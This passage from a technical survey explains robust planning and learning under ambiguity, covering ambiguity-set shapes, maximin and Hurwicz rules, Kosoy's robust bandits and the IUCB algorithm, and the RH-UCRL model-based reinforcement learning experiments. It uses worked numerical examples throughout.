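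The adversary removes about 6% of the value of a one-step task, 44% for the ten-step task, and 94% for a fifty-step task. This loss can easily change a decision. If the robot could instead take a sure reward of 0.25, an ordinary planner would attempt the ten-step task and a robust planner would take the sure reward.

Whether this is too cautious depends on what causes the uncertainty. If the robot may have a worn wheel, the wear could lower the success probability of every step to 0.85, and 0.20 is the correct worst case. But if the uncertainty is about the wind, and the robot takes five steps north and five steps south, a wind that lowers the probability to 0.85 in one direction raises it to 0.95 in the other. The true worst case is then 0.85⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 0.34. A rectangular set cannot express this link, so it permits a headwind in both directions. Osband and Van Roy make the corresponding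 criticism of UCRL2, which is too optimistic because its rectangular set permits the best case for every state and action at once.

The wind example also shows why planning is harder when the set keeps such links. At the start, a north wind and a south wind are equally bad for the whole trip. Halfway through, only a headwind on the remaining steps is bad, so an agent that replans then guards against a different worst case than it did at the start. Rectangularity prevents this change, and economists have used the same condition to keep cautious plans consistent over time.

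One compromise, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, limits how often the adversary may depart from the estimated probabilities. In the ten-step task, the success probability is 0.33 with one departure and 0.31 with two. The planner can again use dynamic programming if it adds the number of past departures to the state. Grand-Clément points out that this requires the agent to detect each departure, but the agent usually observes only the resulting state, which often doesn't reveal whether one happened.

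### The shape of the ambiguity set

The 0.05 in the example is a radius in *total variation*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Other common sets use different measures of distance. For an estimated distribution *P* and a permitted one *Q*, the three main measures are

$$
\text{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_x \lvert Q(x)-P(x)\rvert, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}
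$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses all three. A *contamination* set instead contains every mixture in which the estimate holds with probability 1 − *R* and anything can happen with probability *R*. Its worst-case value is therefore easy to calculate as (1 − *R*) times the ordinary expected value plus *R* times the value of the worst state.

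The table gives each set the radius that lowers a success probability of 0.9 to 0.85, then applies the same radius to safer steps.

| Set | Radius | Estimate 0.9 | Estimate 0.99 | Estimate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Contamination | 0.056 | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.0122 | 0.85 | 0.971 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0278 | 0.85 | 0.973 | 1 |

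The sets differ most in the last column. The KL and chi-squared formulas divide by *P*(*x*), so no distribution within a finite radius can give any probability to an outcome that the estimate rules out. A planner using either set therefore allows for errors in the model's probabilities, but not for outcomes the model treats as impossible. This is dangerous if the model comes from data in which a rare failure never occurred. Total variation and contamination guard against such a failure, but they also add about five points of risk to a step that is actually safe.

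*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the worst case over the chi-squared set to a search over a single number. For small radii, the worst-case value is the expected value minus the square root of the product of the radius and the variance, so the planner in effect penalizes variable outcomes. For the step with success probability 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.05.

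At equal radius, the contamination set lies inside the total-variation set, as *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes. A larger set gives the adversary more options and makes the planner more cautious, so total variation is the more conservative of the two, although the paper concludes the opposite. With a radius of 0.05, contamination lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.855, and total variation lowers it to 0.85.

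### The case for maximin

A second version of the Ellsberg paradox, with a single urn, shows how people's choices break the sure-thing principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and each winning bet pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". But the second choice only adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first, which under the principle should make no difference. Maximin over all possible proportions reproduces both preferences. The worst-case expected payoffs are $33 for red and $0 for black, and $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow".

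Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that an agent follows this rule, valuing each act by its lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities, exactly when its preferences satisfy six axioms. Four are standard: the agent can rank all acts consistently, its ranking has no sudden jumps, it never prefers an act that does worse in every case, and it isn't indifferent between everything. The other two replace the classical independence axiom, under which a preference between two acts must stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. *Certainty independence* requires this only if the third act has a constant payoff. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a random mixture of them at least as much.

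Independence is weakened because mixing can cancel out uncertainty. In the two-urn example, bets on red and on black from the unknown urn were each worth $40. If a fair coin decides the colour, the agent wins with probability one half whatever is in the urn, so the combined bet is worth $50. Full independence would require it to be worth $40. The agent with the two doors gains from flipping a coin for the same reason.

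The theorem assumes in an axiom that the agent dislikes uncertainty, so it doesn't show that a rational agent must dislike it. It also derives the set of probabilities from preferences the agent already has, so a designer can't use it to decide how large to make an ambiguity set. The designer can instead choose the size statistically, by building the set from data so that it contains the true probabilities 95% of the time. The robust policy then achieves at least its calculated worst-case value with a probability of at least 95%.

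### Softer rules

Critics of maximin usually object that it ignores everything except the worst case. A maximin agent prefers a sure reward of 0.5 to one known only to lie between 0.49 and 10. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving weight *t* to the worst case and 1 − *t* to the best. With *t* = 0.9, the uncertain reward is worth 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.44, so the agent chooses it over the sure 0.5.

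Over many steps, the result depends on whether the agent applies the mixture to the whole task or to each step. If each of the ten steps has a success probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the probability of completing the task is 0.60 in the best case and 0.20 in the worst. Weighting these equally gives 0.40, which is more optimistic than the original estimate of 0.35. Weighting the best and worst cases equally at each step gives 0.9 per step, and so 0.35 for the task. Step-by-step planning therefore can't calculate the mixture for the whole task, in line with the result of Benyamine and colleagues.

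Other proposals keep the adversary but weaken it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that blends the worst case with the expected value, and work that avoids excessive caution by using sets that keep some links between states. In one kind of *soft-robust* planning, the adversary may choose any distribution over the outcomes that the estimate allows, but moving away from the estimate adds a penalty to the value it is trying to minimize. Suppose a step has success probability 0.9 and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the penalty equals the KL divergence. The adversary lowers the probability to 0.77, which adds a penalty of 0.07, so the step is worth 0.84. Grand-Clément warns that "soft-robust" has several meanings, and some authors use it for planning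 with several models at once.

The penalised version is equivalent to a *risk-sensitive* objective called entropic risk. Similarly, *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes, equals the worst expected outcome over all distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/λ. Risk-sensitive agents are therefore robust agents in a mathematical sense, although they are cautious even when they know the odds exactly.

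Risk sensitivity isn't always milder either. With λ = ⅔, applying conditional value at risk at every step of the ten-step task raises the failure probability per step from 0.1 to 0.15 and again gives a value of 0.20. Applying it once to the whole task raises the overall failure probability from 0.65 to 0.98, leaving a value of 0.02.

Kosoy has considered replacing maximin with Hurwicz's mixture and found that, for a single decision, maximin can give the same result if it is applied to a different set of distributions. The new set is made by moving every permitted distribution part of the way towards the one that is best for the action the mixture recommends. Any action that maximin recommends on the new set is also optimal under the mixture on the original set. Suppose a bet pays 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 and otherwise pays nothing, while the alternative pays 0.5 for certain.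 With equal weights on the best and worst cases, the mixture values the bet at 0.55. Moving the probabilities halfway towards 0.9 gives a range of 0.55 to 0.9, so maximin also values the bet at 0.55. The drawback is that the new set depends on the agent's goals as well as on the evidence.

Requiring learnability restricts the choice of decision rule further. Kosoy calls a rule learnable if, as the agent becomes more patient, one way of behaving comes close to the best achievable value under every hypothesis, with value measured by the rule itself. Maximin and Hurwicz's mixture both pass this test for finite environments without traps. Rules that never assign a lower value to a larger ambiguity set also seem to pass, but for the uninteresting reason that they treat whatever is unknown as favorable to the agent. An agent that bets on action C forever has no regret as measured by such a rule.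 A rule can fail the test if it adds the worst case for one reward to the worst or best case for another.

It is an open question whether any other continuous rules are learnable. If no others are, that would support maximin in a way that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't, because none of their axioms concerns what an agent can learn.

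## Learning which worst case is true: robust bandits

A robust planner knows its ambiguity sets from the start, but often an agent knows only the kind of constraint its environment obeys and has to learn the numbers from experience. In Kosoy's robust bandits, which the thesis calls "imprecise", the agent is optimistic about which constraints hold and plans for the worst case they allow.

### The setting

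Each arm has a fixed ambiguity set that the agent doesn't know at first. Together these sets make up the true hypothesis $h^*$, which belongs to a known class. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent pulls an arm *a*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(a)$, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent observes a random outcome from that distribution and works out its reward from the arm and the outcome.

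If $V_h$ is the maximin value of hypothesis *h*, the robust regret over *N* rounds is

$$
N\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big], \qquad V_h = \max_a \min_{P\in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]
$$

In the traffic example, an arm is a setting of the lights, the outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total waiting time. Kosoy assumes there are no queues, so a driver's chance of meeting a red light is the share of time it is red, and a driver who meets one waits half its length on average. Suppose the lights at both intersections repeat every 60 seconds. In each cycle, the light is red for *b* seconds on the beach road and *c* seconds on the cinema road, and it is red on the crossing road for the rest of the cycle. The average wait on the beach road, counting drivers who don't have to stop, is then *b*/60 × *b*/2, or *b*²/120 seconds.

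Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 crossing trips a day. In the worst case, every leisure driver takes the road with the longer red light. The best robust setting makes the two red lights equally long, because lengthening the shorter one helps the crossing drivers without changing the worst case for leisure drivers. The best length is 30 seconds, which guarantees a total wait of 150 minutes.

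Now suppose the algorithm doesn't know whether there are 150 or 300 crossing trips. With 150, the best setting is 20 seconds and the guaranteed wait is 100 minutes. This is the more promising hypothesis, so an optimistic algorithm starts with 20 seconds. If there are 300, the total wait is 167 minutes, and the algorithm loses 17 minutes a day until the traffic counts rule out 150.

This example also shows how much weaker robust regret is than the usual standard. If everybody happened to choose the beach every day, the city could keep the cinema road's light red nearly all the time and cut the total wait to about 100 minutes, but robust regret would still compare the algorithm with 150 minutes.

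Classical theory treats an opponent more strictly in *adversarial bandits*, where the agent is compared with the best single arm in hindsight. A standard algorithm, Exp3, chooses arms at random and favours those that have given high rewards. For *K* arms its regret is about √(*KN*), up to logarithmic factors. If the two lights are set in whole seconds, they have 59 × 59 = 3,481 settings, so this bound is uninformative for the first nine years. Other adversarial methods can handle more arms if the reward depends on the arm in a regular way, but drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light crosses a threshold. Kosoy instead assumes only that the set of possible responses depends regularly on the arm.

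### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, adapts upper confidence bounds to this setting. It works in cycles:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the confidence set.
2. Choose the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value.
3. Pull that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, and keep an average of the outcomes in this cycle.
4. Stop when the average is too far from every mean outcome that the hypothesis permits for chance to explain the difference.
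5. Remove the hypotheses that this average refutes, and go back to step 2.

The agent repeats one arm because a single outcome reveals little. The average of several permitted means is itself a permitted mean, because an ambiguity set contains all mixtures of its members. The average outcome should therefore approach the set of means that the true hypothesis permits, no matter how the adversary varies its choices. The margin allowed between the average and this set shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pulls, as in ordinary UCB.

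The regret proof also resembles the one for UCB. If the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set, the chosen hypothesis has a maximin value of at least $V_{h^*}$. As long as the average outcome stays within the margin, the average reward can't be much below that value. This step requires the reward to be convex in the outcome and not to change too steeply. The agent may therefore act on a false hypothesis for a long time, but it loses little while the outcomes remain consistent with that hypothesis, and it learns something when they stop being consistent.

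Suppose the margin after *τ* pulls is *c*/√*τ*. A cycle of that length loses at most about *c*√*τ*, and *J* cycles that share *N* pulls lose at most about *c*√(*JN*). What remains is to show that there can't be many cycles, which depends on the form of the hypotheses. Kosoy's bound for hypotheses that consist of linear equations is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$
Z^2\Big(\frac{1}{S}+1\Big)R\,\sqrt{W N}
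$$

where *Z* is the number of unknown parameters and *W* the number of equations. The number of arms doesn't appear, so the bound still applies when there are infinitely many.

*R* and *S* have no counterpart in the classical theory. *R* is a generalised condition number. It is large when an outcome can nearly satisfy a hypothesis's equations and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis permits. *S* is a generalised sine, which measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the outcome space. Suppose the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and the equations describe a line. If the line passes through the centre, any point of the disc within 0.01 of the line is also within 0.01 of a permitted mean. If the line only touches the edge, the point of contact is the only permitted mean, and a point of the disc within 0.01 of the line can be 0.14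 away from it. Violations are therefore harder to detect when the angle is small, and the bound grows as *S* approaches zero.

Kosoy also proves a logarithmic bound for problems with a positive gap. To see why a gap helps, suppose that every false hypothesis at least as promising as the truth has a maximin value at least *g* above the true one. If the agent earns Δ less per round than the true maximin value, it falls short of the chosen hypothesis's value by at least *g* + Δ. The cycle therefore ends after about (*c*/(*g* + Δ))² pulls, and the agent loses at most about *c*²/(4*g*) over the cycle. This limit doesn't increase with the length of the cycle, and *c*² increases only with the logarithm of *N*.

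Without a gap, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √*N*. Kosoy proved lower bounds for special cases, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a simple argument. Robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is a fixed linear function of its features. Earlier work had shown that regret of order √*N* is unavoidable in linear bandits, and an adversary in the robust problem can always choose to behave like one.

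Optimism is hardly necessary in the traffic example, because the traffic counts reveal both unknown constants whatever the lights do. It matters more in Kosoy's medical example, where a doctor sets the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. The probability of the first symptom depends on the doses and on an unknown number specific to the patient. The second symptom is unpredictable, and the probability of the third depends on which of the other two are present. Some doses may reveal nothing about the patient's number, so an algorithm that never varied the treatment could miss a better one.

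### Why inequalities are hard to learn

The bound requires each hypothesis's constraints to be equations about the mean outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 600". Kosoy chose this restriction because it makes the proof much easier, and also found that inequalities about the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds.

Suppose each arm and each hypothesis is a direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and an arm's expected reward is at least the cosine of the angle between it and the true hypothesis. The best arm points in the direction of the true hypothesis and guarantees 1. The adversary sets the reward to exactly ½ on every arm that guarantees ½ or less, and to the guaranteed amount on the others. Until the agent finds an arm within 60 degrees of the right direction, every reward is ½, and it loses ½ per round relative to the best arm. A random direction is that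 close about once in 20 million tries. Searching systematically doesn't help much, because each failure rules out only the hypotheses within 60 degrees of the arm, so the agent should expect to lose millions in total reward before it finds a good arm.

If the expected reward equals the cosine instead, and there is no noise, 100 pulls are enough. The agent tries one arm along each axis and works out the direction from the rewards. More generally, each average outcome gives an equation that the true parameters must satisfy. If the current hypothesis doesn't satisfy it, the outcome refutes that hypothesis and the remaining set loses at least one dimension. Without noise, the number of refutations therefore can't exceed the number of unknown parameters. With noise, each refutation narrows the set instead of removing a dimension, but the number of cycles still grows only logarithmically.

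Inequalities are less harmful when there are few arms, because the agent can try them all. In the earlier example with three actions, the agent needed only one payoff from B to learn which hypothesis was true.

Equations also limit what hypotheses can express. If the agent observes only the reward, an equation about its mean either fixes the mean or leaves it unconstrained, so the only possible hypotheses are ordinary bandits and complete ignorance. Expressing anything in between requires richer outcomes. One of Kosoy's solutions is to include the square and higher powers of the reward in the outcome, so that hypotheses can constrain its variance as well as its mean. Another is to constrain conditional probabilities, as in the medical example. *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy's commentary on the thesis, notes that hypotheses of this kind have well-behaved values of *R* and *S*.

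### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear equations with a robust version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. Their algorithm maintains a prediction of the outcome distribution for every action. It then chooses the probabilities *p* with which to play the actions. In one form, the coefficient is

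$$
\min_{p}\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\Big(V_h-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat r(a)]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat P(a)\to h(a))\big]\Big)
$$

Here $\hat P(a)$ is the predicted distribution and $\hat r(a)$ is the predicted reward. *D* is the distance from the prediction to the nearest distribution that *h* permits, which is zero if *h* permits the prediction. The number γ sets the value of information in units of reward. A hypothesis produces a large value if its maximin value is high and the agent's actions are unlikely to show whether it is false.

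Suppose the agent predicts that arm A pays 1 on 60% of pulls and arm B on 50%, and that both otherwise pay nothing. Under one hypothesis, both predictions are correct. Under another, the prediction for A is correct but B is guaranteed to pay at least 80% of the time. If the agent always pulls A, it never tests the second hypothesis and may be losing 0.2 per round. If it always pulls B, it loses 0.1 per round when the first hypothesis is true. With γ = 10, the formula has the agent pull B on 39% of rounds, which reduces the larger of the two terms to 0.039. Unlike IUCB, this algorithm doesn't commit to the most promising hypothesis, so optimism isn't the only way to learn which constraints hold.

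Prediction is harder with ambiguity sets than with exact hypotheses. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the arm always gives 0.8. A forecaster who keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis but overestimates the reward every time. Appel and Kosoy solve this with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money when the market's predictions are far from what that hypothesis permits, and a separate pessimistic bettor makes money when the market overestimates rewards. The market limits both kinds of error by setting its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, which prevents any bettor from profiting forever.

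For a finite class of N hypotheses, the limit on total squared prediction error is ln(2N/δ), where δ is the permitted failure probability. When δ is 1%, the limit is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. Adding hypotheses therefore makes accurate prediction only slightly harder, but it can also raise the decision-estimation coefficient.

If the coefficient shrinks as a power of the allowed prediction error, and a good enough predictor exists, an algorithm can keep regret growing no faster than *N* to some fixed power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can do this. The bounds are not tight. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as the square root of the error, the upper bound grows as *N* to the power ¾ and the lower bound as √*N*, leaving aside the predictor's contribution.

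For Kosoy's linear problem, the new method reduces the factor *Z*² in the regret bound to *Z*. With ten unknown parameters, this factor falls from 100 to 10. The bound now depends on dimension as it does in ordinary linear bandits, so robustness does not worsen that dependence.

Low regret against every hypothesis also helps in benign environments, where several hypotheses can be true at once. In the traffic example, suppose the class includes the hypothesis that all leisure drivers go to the beach. If they do, both this hypothesis and the looser one are true, and the algorithm must approach the better guarantee of 100 minutes on average. With only the looser hypothesis in the class, the guarantee would be no better than 150 minutes.

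### What a computer can solve

None of these regret bounds limits how long the agent takes to choose an arm. In the commentary on the thesis, Kosoy suggested that no efficient algorithm was known probably because nobody had got around to finding one, rather than because the problem was very difficult. Kosoy and Pathak have since shown that this was right for one special case but too optimistic for several closely related ones.

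In their tractable case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that must stay away from the tangent case described above. Their first algorithm learns what the adversary can do by maintaining an ellipsoid of combinations of arms and mean outcomes that it treats as possible. If some arm has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the agent plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid gives the highest reward. It repeats the chosen arm for a fixed number of rounds and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside it.

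The agent is optimistic in assuming that the adversary can do little beyond what it has already done, and pessimistic in assuming that it will do the worst it can within those limits. Each enlargement of the ellipsoid more than doubles a measure of its volume, so only a logarithmic number of enlargements can occur. The agent also never has to learn about options that the adversary doesn't use.

This algorithm's regret grows as *N* to the power ⅔. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working from their notes, improved this to √*N*. For a million rounds, the main factor in the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The improved algorithm penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them, and stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against its current hypothesis is strong enough.

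To choose an arm, the algorithm solves a max-min problem. For balls, the inner minimization is convex, so the algorithm can convert it into an equivalent maximization. This leaves a single quadratic problem with a small, fixed number of constraints, which an existing method can solve efficiently.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, instead of a ball.
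- The arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, instead of a ball.
- The equations also depend linearly on the arm in a more complicated way, through products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

The simplex is the natural choice when the agent sees one of finitely many results, such as the eight possible combinations of three symptoms. NP-hardness describes how computation grows with problem size, so a case that small may still be manageable. In all three variants, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would have difficulty computing its best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

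### When no exact hypothesis is true

The main motive for this work is that the usual realizability assumption tends to fail when the environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may lie outside it. If both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent that their assumptions exclude. Kosoy and Pathak call this the *grain of truth problem*. It is especially relevant to their interest in AI alignment because an AI system has to learn about people and other AI systems that may be as complex as it is.

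One alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and compete with the best policy in a given class, but in reinforcement learning such guarantees are often impossible or need far too much data. With robust hypotheses, Alice doesn't have to describe Bob's whole strategy if she can learn a constraint that his moves always satisfy.

*Infra-Bayesianism* is the wider theory that Kosoy and Appel developed around this idea. Its basic objects, infradistributions, generalise ambiguity sets just as ambiguity sets generalise single distributions (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*). *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that the theory was motivated by the failure of realizability. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy says the theory also addresses the problem of environments that can predict what the agent will do and treat it better or worse accordingly.

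An infra-Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability and averages their worst cases, so it isn't optimistic across hypotheses as IUCB is. Kosoy called the thesis "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian" because its bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class and don't use a prior. The thesis was partly a test of whether robust learning would need impossible amounts of data even in a simple linear model. It found that robust learning doesn't need that much data in such a model, but the traffic and medical cases are only illustrations, and the results don't yet show how well these algorithms would work in practice.

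### Is worst-case choice paralysing?

Critics of infra-Bayesianism object that planning for the worst case is a strange way to choose actions. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan their days around it. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. For example, one of its hypotheses can set an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds.

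The objection is weak if a stroke is equally likely whatever the agent does, because the worst case then lowers the value of every action by the same amount. The difficult cases are those where acting is riskier than doing nothing.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each delivery, loses 1,000 in a collision and earns 0 by staying in its depot. A strict hypothesis limits the probability of a collision to 1 in 10,000 per delivery, while a loose one permits any probability. Going out earns at least 0.90 on average under the strict hypothesis, but could lose the robot 1,000 under the loose one.

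A min-min agent stays in the depot forever, because no evidence can refute the loose hypothesis. A max-min agent goes out immediately, because the strict hypothesis is more promising. An infra-Bayesian agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely can plan to deliver until its first collision and then stop. Under the loose hypothesis this plan loses at most 1,000, so it is worthwhile if the robot expects to make at least about 1,200 deliveries. The reply to the critics therefore holds for the max-min agent, and for the infra-Bayesian agent if it plans far enough ahead.

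But the max-min agent goes out because it is optimistic, before it has any evidence that collisions are rare, and learning corrects the optimism only later. If the true collision rate is 1 in 100, the robot loses about 9 per delivery on average. Two collisions in 200 deliveries would be strong evidence against the strict hypothesis, under which their probability is at most about 1 in 5,000. By then the robot has typically lost about 1,800. That loss is acceptable over a long run if the robot can be repaired, but not if the first collision destroys it.

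The reply also assumes that the strict hypothesis is in the class. If the class lacks it, a max-min robot stays in its depot no matter how safe the roads are, so "what cannot be learned" means whatever the designer's hypotheses leave undetermined.

Finally, an upper limit on the probability of a stroke or a collision is an inequality. A robot with one route can test such a limit easily. But if it has a huge number of routes and only a few are safe, it may face the same search as the agent with 100 dimensions. It could learn the safe routes in principle, but it could make millions of bad trips before finding one.

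## Learning robust behaviour in sequential tasks

In a robust bandit, each round starts fresh, so an adversary's choice affects only the current reward. In a sequential task, that choice can also leave the agent in a worse state for the rest of the run. The agent therefore has to learn how the environment responds to its own actions and the adversary's, and plan many steps ahead with a model that is still partly wrong.

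*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) applies the max-min design to this setting with neural networks. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, adds an adversary to H-UCRL, an optimistic algorithm that Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2020. In the paper's motivating example, a car's braking system, the agent controls the brakes and the adversary controls conditions such as ice on the road. The agent can learn from data how the car responds to a given brake pressure on a given surface, but not which surface comes next, so it prepares for the worst one.

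### How RH-UCRL chooses

An ensemble of five networks predicts the next state from the current state and both parties' actions. It supplies an average prediction μ and a measure σ of the networks' disagreement. Any dynamics within βσ of μ count as plausible, where β sets the width of the margin. Instead of searching through them directly, the algorithm gives its planner an extra control η, with a setting between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the state:

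$$
\tilde f(s,a,\bar a) = \mu(s,a,\bar a) + \beta\,\eta(s,a,\bar a)\,\sigma(s,a,\bar a)
$$

Here *a* is the agent's action and *ā* the adversary's. Curi and colleagues call η a *hallucinated* control because it exists only in the planner's calculations. Suppose the model predicts that the car will slow to 20 km/h in the next step, with σ = 3 and β = 1. The planner can choose any speed from 17 to 23 km/h. Treating η as a control lets an ordinary control method search for a good policy and favourable dynamics at the same time. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and η has less effect.

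For an agent policy π and an adversary policy π̄, let *J*ᵒ be the expected return under the most favourable settings of η, and *J*ᵖ the expected return under the least favourable. Each episode has three steps:

1. Choose the agent's policy π with the highest optimistic guarantee, which is the minimum of *J*ᵒ(π, π̄) over all adversary policies.
2. Choose the adversary's policy that makes *J*ᵖ as low as possible against that π.
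3. Run both policies in the real system and update the model.

At the end, RH-UCRL returns the policy with the highest *J*ᵖ among those it has run. It thus explores by the max-min rule and deploys by min-min. H-UCRL is the special case in which the adversary has only one policy.

Step 1 picks the favourable dynamics after the adversary's policy, whereas the max-min rule picks the hypothesis first. If policies are unrestricted, the order makes no difference, because η can depend on the adversary's action, so the planner can fix its response to every possible action in advance.

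Suppose the car has two braking policies, and the model gives these estimates of the return, with their margins:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 8 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Pulsed braking | 6 ± 1 | 7 ± 5 |

The optimistic guarantee is 5 for gentle braking, whose optimistic estimate is lowest on ice, and 7 for pulsed braking, whose optimistic estimate is lowest on a dry road. The agent therefore chooses pulsed braking. The lowest pessimistic estimate for that policy is 2, on ice, so the adversary chooses ice. If testing pulsed braking on ice narrows the estimate to 3 ± 1, the policy's optimistic guarantee falls to 4, and the agent switches to gentle braking. If the test gives 9 ± 1 instead, the agent stays with pulsed braking, which now guarantees at least 5.

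An adversary that used the average predictions would choose the dry road, where the predicted return is 6 rather than 7, and would never test the ice. The agent would then keep using pulsed braking even if its true return on ice were 3, while gentle braking could guarantee about 4. It is therefore not enough for the agent alone to explore.

The regret proof also depends on the adversary's pessimism. The best policy's true guarantee can't exceed the chosen policy's optimistic guarantee, which is no higher than *J*ᵒ against the adversary played. The chosen policy's true guarantee is at least *J*ᵖ against the same adversary. The loss in an episode is therefore at most *J*ᵒ − *J*ᵖ for the pair of policies that the algorithm runs. In the first episode above, this difference is 12 − 2 = 10. Running the pair produces the data that reduce it.

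The resulting bound on robust regret over *T* episodes of *H* steps contains a factor *C^H*, because an error in one predicted state feeds into every later prediction. *C* depends on how sharply the dynamics, the policies and the uncertainty estimates can change, and it always exceeds 1. If *C* is 2, twenty steps contribute a factor of about a million. For Gaussian process models, a class of statistical models with well-understood error margins, the bound grows more slowly than *T* under common smoothness assumptions. The bound requires calibrated margins, but in the experiments Curi and colleagues recalibrated their networks and fixed β at 1, which does not guarantee calibration.

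### What the experiments found

A first test used a pendulum that starts hanging down and has to swing upright. A robust baseline without deliberate exploration never learned the manoeuvre. H-UCRL learned it, but its performance dropped a lot as the disturbances grew stronger, while RH-UCRL's dropped less.

Curi and colleagues then used six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The adversary pushed on parts of the robot's body, such as the torso or a foot. RH-UCRL and its variants trained for 200 episodes. Two earlier methods that also train against adversaries, RARL and RAP, trained for 1,000 because they can learn only from data collected with their current policy. Curi and colleagues then froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it for another 200 episodes. The new adversary is a harder test than the original one, which the agent may have adapted to.

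No algorithm had the best average return on all six robots, but RH-UCRL clearly had the best worst-case returns overall. It was the only method to find a robust policy for keeping an inverted pendulum upright, a task on which H-UCRL did well on average but badly in the worst case. On most robots, RH-UCRL matched or beat H-UCRL on both measures, which suggests that an adversary can help an agent explore by taking it to states it wouldn't reach alone.

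Comparing RH-UCRL with two variants shows where the exploration matters. *BestResponse* keeps the agent's optimism but gives the adversary average predictions, and *MiniMax* uses average predictions for both. Both variants had lower worst-case returns. On the inverted pendulum, BestResponse learned to cope with its training adversary but failed against the new one.

The clearest failure came in a separate experiment, where the adversary could change only the robot's mass. In the inverted pendulum task, the adversary in BestResponse quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another. The agent learned to handle that mass but did poorly at others. The variants did better when the agent and the adversary shared one set of actions, perhaps because the agent's exploration then tested the adversary's options too.

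Each result is based on only five runs. The new adversary may also not have found the worst disturbance in its 200 episodes, so the true worst-case returns could be lower. RARL and RAP had five times as many episodes, but 1,000 is few for methods that learn without a model, so the comparison reflects how fast they learn more than how well they eventually perform.

### Facing an opponent

RH-UCRL requires the learner to control the adversary during training, for instance by taking the car to an icy test track. But the adversary may be another driver, whom the learner can't direct and may not fully observe. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) studied a narrow version of this problem in which, as Appel and Kosoy describe it, each ambiguity set is either a single distribution or a set that the agent knows in advance.

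*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a more general opponent. In a *Markov game*, two players act in each state, and both actions affect the reward and the next state. Here the agent sees the rewards and states but never the opponent's actions. Tian and colleagues showed that the agent can't efficiently compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Over *K* episodes of *H* steps, its regret against that policy can be of order √(2^*H* *K*), or *K* if that is smaller. With 20 steps, regret may grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first million. But their algorithm's regret against the game's maximin value is of order *K* to the power ⅔, regardless of how many actions the opponent has.

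Appel and Kosoy reduced the power to ½. For episodes in which the total reward is limited to about 1, their bound is

$$
H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}
$$

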